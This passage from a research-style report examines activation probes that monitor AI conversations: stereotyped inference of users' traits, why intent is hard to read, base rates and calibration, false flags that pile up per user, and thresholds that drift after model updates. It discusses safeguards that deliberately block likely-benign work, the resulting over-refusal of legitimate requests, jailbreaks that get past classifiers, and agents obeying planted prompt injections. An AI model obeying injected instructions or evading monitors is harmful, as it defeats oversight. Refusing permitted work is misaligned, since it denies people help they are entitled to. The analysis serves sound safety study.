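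These directions clearly affect the model's replies. But the researchers set the values themselves, and pushing hard along a direction can put the model in a state that ordinary conversations rarely produce. The experiment shows that the model can respond to such a signal, but not how often it sets the signal correctly for a real person. Greater influence also did not mean greater accuracy. The probes for steering steered the model more successfully than the reading probes did, but they were slightly less accurate than word counts at identifying the trait.

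Chen and colleagues tested their system on 19 real people. After six turns, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 participants had at least a college degree, and nearly all were between 18 and 34, within the system's adult category of 18 to 64. Always guessing "adult, college-educated woman" would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming that the two participants over 35 were under 65. Across all turns, the system was right more often about men (70.4%) than about women (58.6%).

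A probe trained on invented users who display their traits through stereotypes may learn the stereotype instead of the trait. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided this by training probes only on short introductions in which a user either stated a trait or gave no information about it. The probes classified every introduction correctly in the later layers of all three models tested.

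The researchers then simulated six-round conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits, in which the user never mentioned their background. The probe on Google's Gemma model classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of conversations on neutral topics and 98.8% of those in which the user asked about things like miso soup. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. On age, the probes for both models came to favour "child" even in neutral conversations, so a company that used them to find underage users would have restricted many adults.

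Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. Llama's readings gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations in which the user had stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with another gender. For several groups of Gemma users, the reading matched the stereotype more often than it matched the user's own statement. The models' answers usually didn't reveal the stereotyped reading. When users who had said nothing about their background asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", at most 2% of the answers named the stereotyped group.

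The simulated users all spoke in templates, and the stereotypes were mostly American, so these percentages don't carry over to real traffic. The probes had also been trained on introductions, which differ from conversations about hobbies. But the researchers found similar effects in the probabilities that the models gave to different words for the user's group, which suggests that the models' inferences had shifted, not just the probe readings. Even a reading that accurately reflects what the model has inferred about a user can therefore be false about the user. A company would need to check such readings against what real users in each group say about themselves, in addition to addressing the legal questions about inferred traits.

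### From the text to a person's intent

Researchers often describe probes and classifiers as detecting "intent", but the labels come from texts. The probe in *Latent Undertow* (2026) classifies "user intent" after training on 29 public datasets of benign and malicious messages. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) has an evaluator read a prompt and judge whether a description of the user's goal is correct. In *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), each task has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, with the purpose written into the prompt. None of these labels depends on what a real sender went on to do, so a probe that predicts them perfectly has learned which intent a text expresses.

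Probes can detect what a user wants well, even where word counts fail. For *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote 120 messages in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either praise or criticism. The messages end the same way in both cases, and only the earlier part conveys the wish, in eight phrasings. Kwon trained a probe on seven of the phrasings and tested it on the eighth. Word counts were right 48% of the time, no better than chance, while the probe on a small Qwen model was right every time at its best layer. With randomly shuffled labels, the probe's accuracy never exceeded 61%.

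In a harder version, the wish was only implied. A birdhouse for the sender's mother's birthday suggested a wish for praise, and one for a portfolio suggested a wish for criticism. Probes on six models were right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for word counts. Here, too, the model often didn't act on the information. The small Qwen model offered unwanted feedback to about a third of the people who wanted praise, until Kwon pushed its activations in the direction of that wish.

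Kwon's senders had no reason to hide their purpose, but someone planning a crime has one and can leave the purpose out. Suppose a burglar and a penetration tester hired by a company to check its building both send the question about the door lock. If the rest of the conversation is also the same, the model computes the same activations for both, apart from small numerical differences, and both get the same reading. Neither a better probe nor a different threshold can separate them. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) makes the same point about identical requests in general.

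Such cases can arise from ordinary questions. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs each query with an innocent and a malicious scenario. In one pair, an employer is checking a candidate's education through official channels, while another person wants to access someone's academic records without consent.

A flag can still be some evidence about a person if people with bad intentions send such requests more often than others do, but that evidence comes from knowing who tends to send the request. Suppose 990 testers and 10 burglars send the question about the lock. All 1,000 get the same reading, and the chance that any one of them is a burglar is 1%, whether the reading is 0.6 or 0.99. A higher reading may mean that the question more closely resembles the harmful examples in the training data, but it doesn't help identify which of the 1,000 people sent it.

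When a novelist writes a chapter in which a character plans a poisoning, the text expresses a harmful intention that belongs to the character. Kwon distinguishes a sender's goal from the beliefs of characters in a story, which earlier researchers had also read from activations. A probe trained to find harmful intent in text won't necessarily separate the character's intent from the novelist's. Its training data would need many stories with dark content and harmless purposes, as well as requests that use a story as a pretext. A novelist may also ask for technical detail that would work in real life. That request is harmful in the sense that matters for blocking it, but the flag is still wrong about the novelist's intent.

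Someone other than the user may have written the text in a pasted document. For example, someone who receives a suspicious email might paste it into a chatbot and ask whether it is a scam. *Latent Undertow* labels scam messages as malicious in its training data, so a probe trained this way could give the conversation a high reading because of what the scammer wrote. It gives the same label to prompt injections, which are instructions written to take control of a model. An attacker can hide these in a document or web page, and a user who asks for a summary of that page is a target of the attack. If the reading comes from the highest-scoring passage, the user's words may not affect it. To connect the flag to the user, the company would at least have to record which part of the conversation produced it and where that part came from.

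When people share an account, the AI company may not know who wrote a given message. A family may use one subscription, and a firm may run a whole team's requests through one business account. Suppose a security firm has 200 employees, each with a 1% chance of a false flag in any week. Their shared account will collect about two false flags a week, or roughly a hundred a year. That many flags from a single user would suggest persistent misuse. Here they come from employees who did nothing wrong, but the AI company can't tell that from the account's record unless it knows how many people use the account.

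A defender of probes could reply that a company often has more context than these cases include. A probe's reading can reflect earlier messages, because the activations at each token depend on everything before it in the conversation. In Kwon's experiment, changing the words before an identical message completely changed the reading. A penetration tester may have spent weeks discussing a contract, a list of permitted targets and drafts of a report, all of which a burglar would have to invent. The company could also verify the tester's identity and employer.

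This reply is right that context can separate people who send the same question, but how well it does so depends on where the context comes from. If it is part of the conversation, anyone can write it. A burglar can claim to be a tester in one sentence, and the lie works if it lowers the probe's reading. A long and consistent history is harder to fake, so it is better evidence than a single claim, but the longer text can also contain more cues that mislead a probe. In the experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, six rounds about food and hobbies sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. On a shared account, the history may also belong to someone else.

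Verified identity is stronger evidence because it comes from outside the text. A client can confirm that it hired the tester, and a burglar can't produce that confirmation by choosing different words. But then the confirmation supports the conclusion about the person, and the probe only gives a reason to look for it. Verification also has limits, because a licensed tester can attack a building that isn't in the contract, and someone else can take over a verified account. The company needs to know whether this person had permission for this job, which a name and a job title don't establish.

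*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* leaves whether historical context helps to future evaluation. To test this, researchers could collect identical requests from people whose authorisation they had independently confirmed and from people who had none, then compare the company's decisions with and without access to history and verified identity. Labels based on reading the conversations could not settle the question, because the people assigning them would face the same ambiguity as the probe.

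## How strong the evidence is and what action it supports

A probe's flag raises the probability that an exchange is harmful, but a company needs to know how high that probability is before it refuses a request or bans someone. That probability depends on the probe's error rates and on how common harmful exchanges are. When harm is rare, even an accurate probe can be wrong about most of the exchanges it flags.

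### What a flag adds

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an exchange is harmful once the probe has flagged it. The share of all exchanges that are harmful and trigger a flag is P(harmful) times the true positive rate. The share that are harmless and trigger a flag is P(harmless) times the false positive rate. Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds that a flagged exchange is harmful:

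P(harmful, given a flag) / P(harmless, given a flag) = [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] × [true positive rate / false positive rate]

or, in the usual short form,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, which is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, and the likelihood ratio comes from the probe reading. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one harmful exchange for every four harmless ones, which is a probability of 20%. In general, the probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

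Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and that a probe catches 90% of harmful exchanges. These figures are invented, and so are the two false positive rates compared here for a million exchanges:

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged, of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged, of 999,900 | 9,999 | 500 |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 | 1,800 |
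| Chance that a flagged exchange is harmful | 0.9% | 15% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. In the first column, a flagged exchange is about 90 times more likely to be harmful than an average one, but more than 99 in 100 flags are wrong. Even a true positive rate of 100% would raise the 15% only to 17%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 false flags.

The base rate matters as much as the probe. With the same likelihood ratio of 1,800, the chance that a flagged exchange is harmful is 95% if one exchange in 100 is harmful, and 2% if only one in 100,000 is. Test results can therefore mislead. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on collections in which half the conversations were high-stakes. Their best probe caught 43% of those at a false positive rate of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 43. About 98% of its flags would be right in such a collection, but only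 about 30% would be right if one conversation in 100 were high-stakes.

Correct flags can't outnumber harmful exchanges, so the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) is at most the base rate of harmful exchanges divided by the share of traffic flagged. Companies do not publish that base rate, but Anthropic's weapons-screening system flagged 0.05% of traffic in its shadow deployment. If, for example, one exchange in 10,000 was harmful, at most one flag in five was correct.

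A company can also estimate the positive predictive value directly by having people label a random sample of flagged exchanges. If they label 30 out of 200 as harmful, the estimate is about 15%, give or take five percentage points. This method doesn't require an estimate of the base rate, but the labellers may be unable to tell an authorised test from a crime.

A flag also hides how high the reading was. At a threshold of 0.5, flags from the invented probe in the first section have a likelihood ratio of 9, but the readings behind them differ greatly in strength:

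| Reading | Harmless requests, of 1,000 | Harmful requests, of 10 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 5 | 4 | 80 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 15 | 3 | 20 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 80 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Below 0.5 | 900 | 1 | 0.11 |

A reading of 0.55 is weak evidence and a reading of 0.95 is much stronger. If a company records only that a flag occurred, anyone who later reviews the account will give both the same weight.

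All these calculations assume that the company knows its false positive rate, and very low rates take a lot of data to establish. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases, n, for showing with confidence 1 − δ that a threshold keeps the false positive rate below α:

n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

Showing with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 5% takes at least 59 harmless cases, and showing that it is below 0.05% takes about 6,000. These numbers are enough only if none of the cases scores above the threshold. The cases must also be independent. Six thousand messages from 50 people would not be, since each person tends to return to the same subjects. In one of Gao's tests, a probe had a respectable AUROC of 0.87, but 23 independent groups of harmless cases were too few to certify any threshold, even for a false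 positive rate of 10%.

### When a reading can serve as a probability

It would be simpler if the reading were itself the probability of harm. This requires calibration, which *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) defines as follows. For every score p that a classifier f can give,

P(Y = 1, given f(X) = p) = p

where Y = 1 means that the case is truly positive. Among all exchanges with a reading of 0.7, 70% should be harmful.

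To check a probe's calibration, researchers sort its readings into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compare the average reading in each bin with the share of cases that are truly positive. Plotting one against the other gives a reliability curve, which lies on the diagonal if calibration is perfect. The expected calibration error is the curve's average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. Suppose half of a probe's readings are near 0.9 but only 60% of those cases are harmful, and the other half are near 0.2 but only 10% are harmful. The error is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

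A probe can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. If we halve every reading, a well-calibrated 0.8 becomes a misleading 0.4, but the order of the cases, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. Conversely, a classifier that scores every case at the base rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any two cases apart.

The usual repair is Platt scaling. It takes the logit z and fits two numbers on labelled data that the probe has not seen:

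calibrated score = sigmoid(a × z + b)

As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, Platt scaling uses a to change the scale of the reading's log-odds and b to shift them. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = −1, an overconfident reading of 0.98 becomes 0.72. The ranking does not change as long as a is positive, so Platt scaling makes the scores better calibrated but does not help the probe separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

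The repair holds only for data like those used to fit it. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) expects calibrated scores to stay reliable on new data from the same distribution. Developers often fit and test probes on collections that are half harmful, and real traffic is nothing like that. If only the base rate changes, the correction is simple:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

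If a probe is perfectly calibrated on a dataset where half the exchanges are harmful (prior odds of 1 to 1), a reading of 0.99 means the odds of harm there are 99 to 1. In traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the same reading means odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%.

McKenzie and colleagues found uneven calibration even before this correction. Their probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across six test collections, but the reliability curves varied widely and were particularly poor for two collections. One contained conversations between doctors and patients and had only 86 test cases, so its curve was probably unreliable. The other contained 540 texts about mental health. On these, the probes also ranked cases worse than nearly all the language models used for comparison, and the researchers concluded that the probes had not robustly learned what "high-stakes" meant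 there. A score of 0.7 could therefore mean something different when a person describes a mental health problem than it does in most conversations.

Most of the curves lay above the diagonal, meaning the probes underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels. On real traffic, the same probes could easily overestimate them, because high-stakes conversations would be much rarer than in the tests. McKenzie and colleagues allowed for the poor calibration in their cascade by sending the conversations with scores closest to the median to the next stage, rather than those closest to 0.5, because a score of 0.5 did not reliably mark the cases where the probe was least certain.

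Newer studies also find raw probe scores unreliable, though they tested probes for properties other than harm. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four open models to detect whether an answer to a medical question was correct. They rewrote each question and answer in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a doctor's shorthand, and casual internet writing. The calibration error averaged 0.341 across the models and styles. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps instead of a smooth curve, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small sample.

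After Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had a calibration error below 0.05, which the researchers count as good. This is partly because the test was small. Each combination had only about 100 statements in up to ten bins, so even a perfectly calibrated probe could show an error of several hundredths by chance. The raw error of 0.341 is too large for chance to explain.

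Their results also show that a probe's calibration can degrade much more than its ranking. When probes trained on textbook prose were tested on the other styles, their AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average, but the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers moved across almost the entire scale. For the Llama model, that threshold was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for doctors' notes and 0.04 for casual writing, so the same reading meant different things in different styles.

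*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable to probes. It compared them with confidence measures based on a model's output, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a score and the truth (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. A linear probe had the lowest Brier score of all the methods, at 0.198, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.184. So a probe can be better calibrated than the alternatives, but the Brier score also rewards good ranking, and 0.184 is not far below the 0.25 from a constant guess.

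Risk scores that don't come from probes can be easier to calibrate. *NEXUS* (2026) reports that Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of one such scorer, used for AI agents' actions, from 0.085 to 0.013 in a test on 128 artificial cases.

A company can avoid the calibration problem by never treating a probe reading as a probability. It can set one threshold, measure the error rates at that threshold on realistic traffic, and use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely a flag is to be correct. It needs calibrated readings if it wants to respond more severely to a reading of 0.95 than to one of 0.75, or to show a reviewer a percentage.

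### From messages to people

So far, the probability has been about one exchange. People who use a model every day give a probe many chances to make a mistake, especially since Anthropic runs its classifiers on every user request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If each of n harmless exchanges has an independent chance p of a false flag, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a probe has a false positive rate of 0.05% per exchange, an innocent user with 100 exchanges has a 5% chance of at least one flag. With 1,000 exchanges, the chance is 39%, and with 10,000 it is over 99%. A company that restricted accounts after a single flag would eventually restrict almost everyone who used its model heavily.

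Real errors are not independent. For that case, Gao puts a user's chance of at least one false flag between p and n × p (or 100%, if that is lower), where p is the false positive rate per exchange and n is the number of exchanges. For 1,000 exchanges at 0.05%, the chance is 0.05% if a user's exchanges either all trigger a false flag or none do, and 50% if no user gets more than one. We therefore can't work out how many people a system will wrongly flag from the false positive rate per exchange alone.

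A probe with a high AUROC can still miss every real case when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. Gao tested probes that predicted whether an AI agent would obey instructions planted by an attacker, with ten attempts at each task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. Gao then set its threshold so that at most 5% of tasks had a false alarm, counting a task if any of its safe attempts raised one. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent had obeyed the attacker at least once. An agent's repeated attempts at a task differ from a person's messages, but an account that collects flags over months raises the same problem, because each message is another chance for a false alarm.

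Probes wrongly flag specialists more often than other users because specialists' harmless questions look like harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues measured false-positive rates of 0.7% for ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% for harmless security questions. If errors were independent, a programmer who sent 20 such prompts would have a 13% chance of being flagged at least once, and a security worker who sent 20 such questions would have a 75% chance.

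A hypothetical example shows how this affects the evidence against a person. A service has a million users with 1,000 exchanges each, and one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. All 100,000 harmful exchanges come from 1,000 people, who send 100 each. The probe again catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of harmless ones, so a flagged exchange has a 15% chance of being harmful. The table compares two ways the false flags might be distributed among users. In the second, 10,000 of the innocent users are specialists whose false positive rate is ten times everyone else's, but the overall rate is still 0.05%.

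| | Same false positive rate for everyone | Ten times higher for specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent users with at least one flag | 393,000 | 374,000 |
| Chance that a user with at least one flag is a misuser | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Innocent users with at least five flags | 170 | 5,000 |
| Chance that a user with at least five flags is a misuser | 85% | 17% |

A flagged exchange has a 15% chance of being harmful, but a flagged user has only a 0.3% chance of being a misuser, because the correct flags are concentrated on 1,000 people while the false ones are spread over hundreds of thousands. The 0.3% figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to ban a user.

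Requiring five flags helps a lot if everyone has the same false positive rate. If specialists have a higher rate, most people with five flags are innocent, and nearly all of those are specialists. The overall false positive rate can't show which situation the company is in, so it would have to measure false flags per user, and separately for people in different kinds of work.

Even the second column is too optimistic, because it assumes that one false flag doesn't make the next more likely for the same person. Suppose someone sends two questions as part of one task, which is either harmful or harmless throughout. Bayes' rule for two flags is

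posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the first flag × likelihood ratio of the second flag, given the first

If the flags were independent, each would have a likelihood ratio of 1,800. With prior odds of 1 to 9,999, two flags would make it 99.7% likely that the task was harmful. But if the first flag was a mistake caused by the subject, a follow-up question on that subject will probably cause the same mistake. If this happens half the time, and the probe still catches 90% of harmful follow-ups, the second flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and raises the probability only from 15% to 24%. If the user sends the same question again, the second flag adds no evidence.

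Repeated flags are better evidence when they come from unrelated tasks or from detectors that make different mistakes. A count of the flags on an account doesn't show whether either is true.

### How sure a company has to be

A probability does not by itself determine what to do. The company also has to weigh the cost of acting against an innocent user, C_FP, and the cost of failing to act against harm, C_FN. If the probability of harm is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is better when

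p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so we can express them in any unit. Here a wrongful refusal costs 1, and the other figures are equally invented:

| Action | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of failing to act | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second check | 0.05 | 9 | 0.6% |
| Refusal | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Ban | 50 | 9 | 85% |

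If the probe's false positive rate is 1%, the 0.9% chance of harm supports only a second check. If the rate is 0.05%, the 15% chance of harm supports a refusal, even though 85% of those refusals will be mistakes, but it does not support a ban.

At a base rate of one in 10,000, a ban requires a likelihood ratio of about 56,000, so a probe that catches 90% of harmful exchanges could flag no more than about one harmless exchange in 62,000. For a refusal, it could flag up to about one harmless exchange in 1,200. By the formula for test size, certifying the stricter rate would take at least 185,000 independent harmless cases.

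The last row may set the cost of failing to ban a misuser too low at 9, because a refusal stops one request, while a ban also stops everything the person would have asked for later. If that cost were 90, a ban would need a probability of 36%. For 15% to be enough, the cost would have to be about 283. But the benefit of a ban depends on what the person will do next, so the relevant probability is the probability that the person is a misuser. In the invented service, that was 0.3% after one flag. After five flags, it was 17% if specialists had a higher false positive rate and 85% if they didn't. At the original costs, a company that overlooked specialists' higher rate would think it had just enough evidence to ban a group of people who were mostly innocent.

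Developers often choose a threshold that implies how bad each kind of error is, without saying so. Kramár and colleagues weighted the rate of false flags on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks, this protects users less than it appears to. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the weights would justify about 1,000 more false flags for every additional attack caught, which amounts to blocking any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being an attack. That may be reasonable when a flag causes only a brief interruption, but a company that reused the threshold for bans would be giving a wrongful ban the same weight as a brief interruption.

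Gao proposes that anyone who deploys a probe should declare how much harm its errors do, along with what counts as one case. He did not measure these harms in his own experiments. They are hard to measure, and they fall on different people, since a wrongful ban harms the user and a missed attack may harm strangers. The formula shows what follows from the values assigned to these harms, but not whether a company has valued a user's lost account fairly.

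### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic accepts more false positives on its most capable models. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it says it deliberately set its safety classifiers to trigger on requests "that we know are likely benign". In cybersecurity, where a probe is part of the system, Anthropic expects this safety margin to block a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. It does not intend to block debugging, log analysis or reverse-engineering malware, but says it may block some of this work too.

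The basic argument for a margin is that if missing a harmful request is bad enough, even a small chance of harm justifies a refusal. When a miss would be extremely harmful, the same argument can support blocking an entire subject without consulting the probe. Anthropic came close to this in biology. It says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It does not say whether the biology classifier is a probe.

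Anthropic gives two more reasons for using a broad classifier. A blocked biology request goes to a less capable model, so the user usually gets a lower-quality answer rather than none. The broad classifier also let Anthropic release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise one. Anthropic estimates that waiting for the more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

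The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks only slightly shift the boundary of what gets through. With a wide margin, the requests just inside the boundary are probably harmless, so a minor jailbreak gains an attacker little. Anthropic says this happened when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities in June 2026. Several weaker models could find the same ones. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also wrongly flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

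Critics of the margin can point to how much legitimate work it affects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent testing affected by the safeguards, Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. The loss was small on a test of longer tasks for AI agents, where Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 22.0% overall, including those the safeguards handed to a weaker model. The harm from a wrong refusal therefore varies greatly with the subject, and is greatest for people in fields such as biology, where Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional research.

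An average across all flagged exchanges can also make a wide margin look better justified than it is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company lowers a threshold so that a probe catches 99% of harmful exchanges instead of 90%, while its false positive rate rises from 0.05% to 0.5%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the chance that a flagged exchange is harmful falls from 15% to 2%. But the additional exchanges flagged at the lower threshold have only a 0.2% chance of being harmful. Blocking them makes sense only if missing a harmful exchange does at least 500 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That is easy to believe for help with a biological weapon, but harder to believe for a vulnerability that other models can already find.

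Anthropic later narrowed the margin in biology by retraining the classifier in August 2026. In its own tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. If so, a better classifier could have prevented most of the earlier blocks, which users faced until Anthropic built one. For cybersecurity, Anthropic again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable.

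The case for setting a probe's threshold low enough to block requests that are likely benign is strongest when the user is told about the refusal and given a substitute answer, but it doesn't extend to enforcement. A low threshold makes each flag weaker evidence of misuse, so a company that deliberately chose one can't count those flags against a user as if it had set the threshold to identify misuse. To use the same probe for enforcement, the company would need a second, much higher threshold, with error rates measured per person.

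## Why a tested threshold can stop holding

A false positive rate measured at launch applies to one probe, at one threshold, on one version of a model, for one population of texts. Gao points out that anyone who applies the rate to other texts or another model is assuming that the scores behave the same way there. That assumption can fail because people send different texts or because the company changes the model. A company can run old prompts through a new model before releasing it, but it can't test a probe on requests that nobody has sent yet.

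### When the inputs change

Gao's tests on AI agents show that a threshold can fail on new inputs even when the model hasn't changed. He set one probe's threshold on 100 cases so that, with 95% confidence, it would raise false alarms in at most 10% of further cases like them. On new tasks from the same benchmark, it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the original 100, the chance of a rate at least this high would have been about 0.2%. The guarantee was sound, but it covered only cases like those he used to set the threshold.

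A change of writing style can have a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues measured this effect in their medical probes, which assess answers rather than users or misuse. Probes trained on textbook prose lost an average of 0.095 in AUROC on other styles. The loss was 0.047 on patients' language, 0.079 on casual writing and 0.144 on doctors' shorthand.

The change at a fixed threshold was larger. The researchers tested each probe on 200 answers, half of them correct. Their accuracy figures imply that, at a threshold of 0.5, the probe for one model, Gemma-3-4B, accepted 93 textbook answers as correct but only 15 answers in doctors' shorthand. The probe for another, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 89 textbook answers and 158 in shorthand. The researchers chose the best layer separately for each style, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a developer who knew only that the texts would be in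 shorthand could not have predicted whether the scores would rise or fall.

Calibration was also worse in the unfamiliar styles, with an average error of between 0.356 and 0.400, compared with 0.231 for textbook prose.

Training probes on all four styles raised their AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by 0.061. But developers can only include the kinds of variation they think of, as Google's failures on very long prompts also showed. When Mishra and colleagues tested their textbook probes on questions from a different medical exam, AUROC fell by 0.21, and rewriting the questions in the original exam's format made no difference. On 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, the probes for the two larger models had AUROCs of 0.695 and 0.680, while the smallest model's probe, at 0.542, did little better than guessing.

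Harmful requests change too. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, argues that attackers change their methods quickly while harmless traffic stays comparatively stable. In that case, the false positive rate stays the same and the true positive rate falls. An innocent user is no more likely to be flagged than before, but a flag is weaker evidence that a request is harmful. If a probe used to catch 90% of harmful requests and now catches 45%, the likelihood ratio of a flag has halved.

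### When the model changes

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version of a model. After the model is updated, the same text produces different activations and therefore a different reading, even if the probe stays the same.

To see how this can ruin a threshold and leave the ranking intact, picture the scores before the sigmoid as two bell curves on one line. Harmless requests have scores centred on 0 and harmful ones on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 cuts off the top 1% of the harmless curve and 75% of the harmful one. Now suppose an update moves both curves by the same amount, while the threshold stays where it is:

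| Both curves move by | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | AUROC | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 | about 850 |
| 0 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 | 75 |
| +1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 | 10 |

The distance between the curves is the same in every row, so a harmful request remains just as likely to score higher than a harmless one. The AUROC measures that likelihood, so a company that checked only the AUROC would not see a problem.

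Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this effect in real updates. They trained linear probes to separate harmful prompts from benign ones and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they replaced the model with a publicly released successor and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates and repeated two of them on a second collection of prompts, for 18 comparisons in total. For each comparison, they trained five probes and repeated the measurement over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it.

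The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within those limits in seven. The largest rise came when a probe for the base version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, met the version trained to follow instructions. Its false positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. Its AUROC changed by only 0.0058, and no other comparison showed a larger change. Four of the updates show the range:

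| Update | False positive rate after, as a multiple of before | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one training stage to the next | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

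The multiples are averages over the 1,000 divisions, which is why the first is higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01. In the last row, the probe almost stopped flagging benign prompts but also missed half of the harmful ones it used to catch.

With the first Mistral update, the likelihood ratio of a flag fell from 39 to 5. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, the chance that a flag was right fell from 28% to 5%. Accounts would also suddenly get more flags after the update, even if their users had not changed their behaviour.

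The results don't show how often this happens in deployed systems. Shire and Kim studied open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and a company may well retrain its probes for every release. Most of the large rises came from updates that turned a base model into an assistant. Those updates make up most of the first nine comparisons, and the rate at least doubled in eight of those nine. In the other nine, which mostly covered newer versions of assistants and later stages of training, the rate doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the contrast.

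An update's effect also depends on the probe's design. When the researchers used the activation at the last position of the prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, the two rates that had doubled in the second group no longer did, but two updates now cut the rate by more than half. A developer therefore can't assume that another team's result for the same update applies to its own probe.

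Some updates also damage the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed while updating two open models in 12 ways. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, rarely mattered. After fine-tuning with small sets of additional weights, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the tests, depending on the method. Probes for personal information degraded most, and probes for harmful requests degraded less. Shire and Kim saw smaller falls in their fine-tuning tests and could not explain the difference, since the models, data and tasks all differed.

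Duan's criteria for an outdated probe use only AUROC, and by those criteria none of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons counts as a failure. Tsatsos also used AUROC to judge that his probes carried over to successor models, so his result doesn't show whether a threshold would have carried over too.

### How the mean and spread explain the change

Benign scores alone determine the false positive rate at a given threshold. Shire and Kim therefore tried to explain its changes with two numbers, the mean μ of the benign scores and their standard deviation σ. Their model moves and stretches the old scores to match the new mean and spread:

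modelled new score = μ(new) + (old score − μ(old)) × σ(new) / σ(old)

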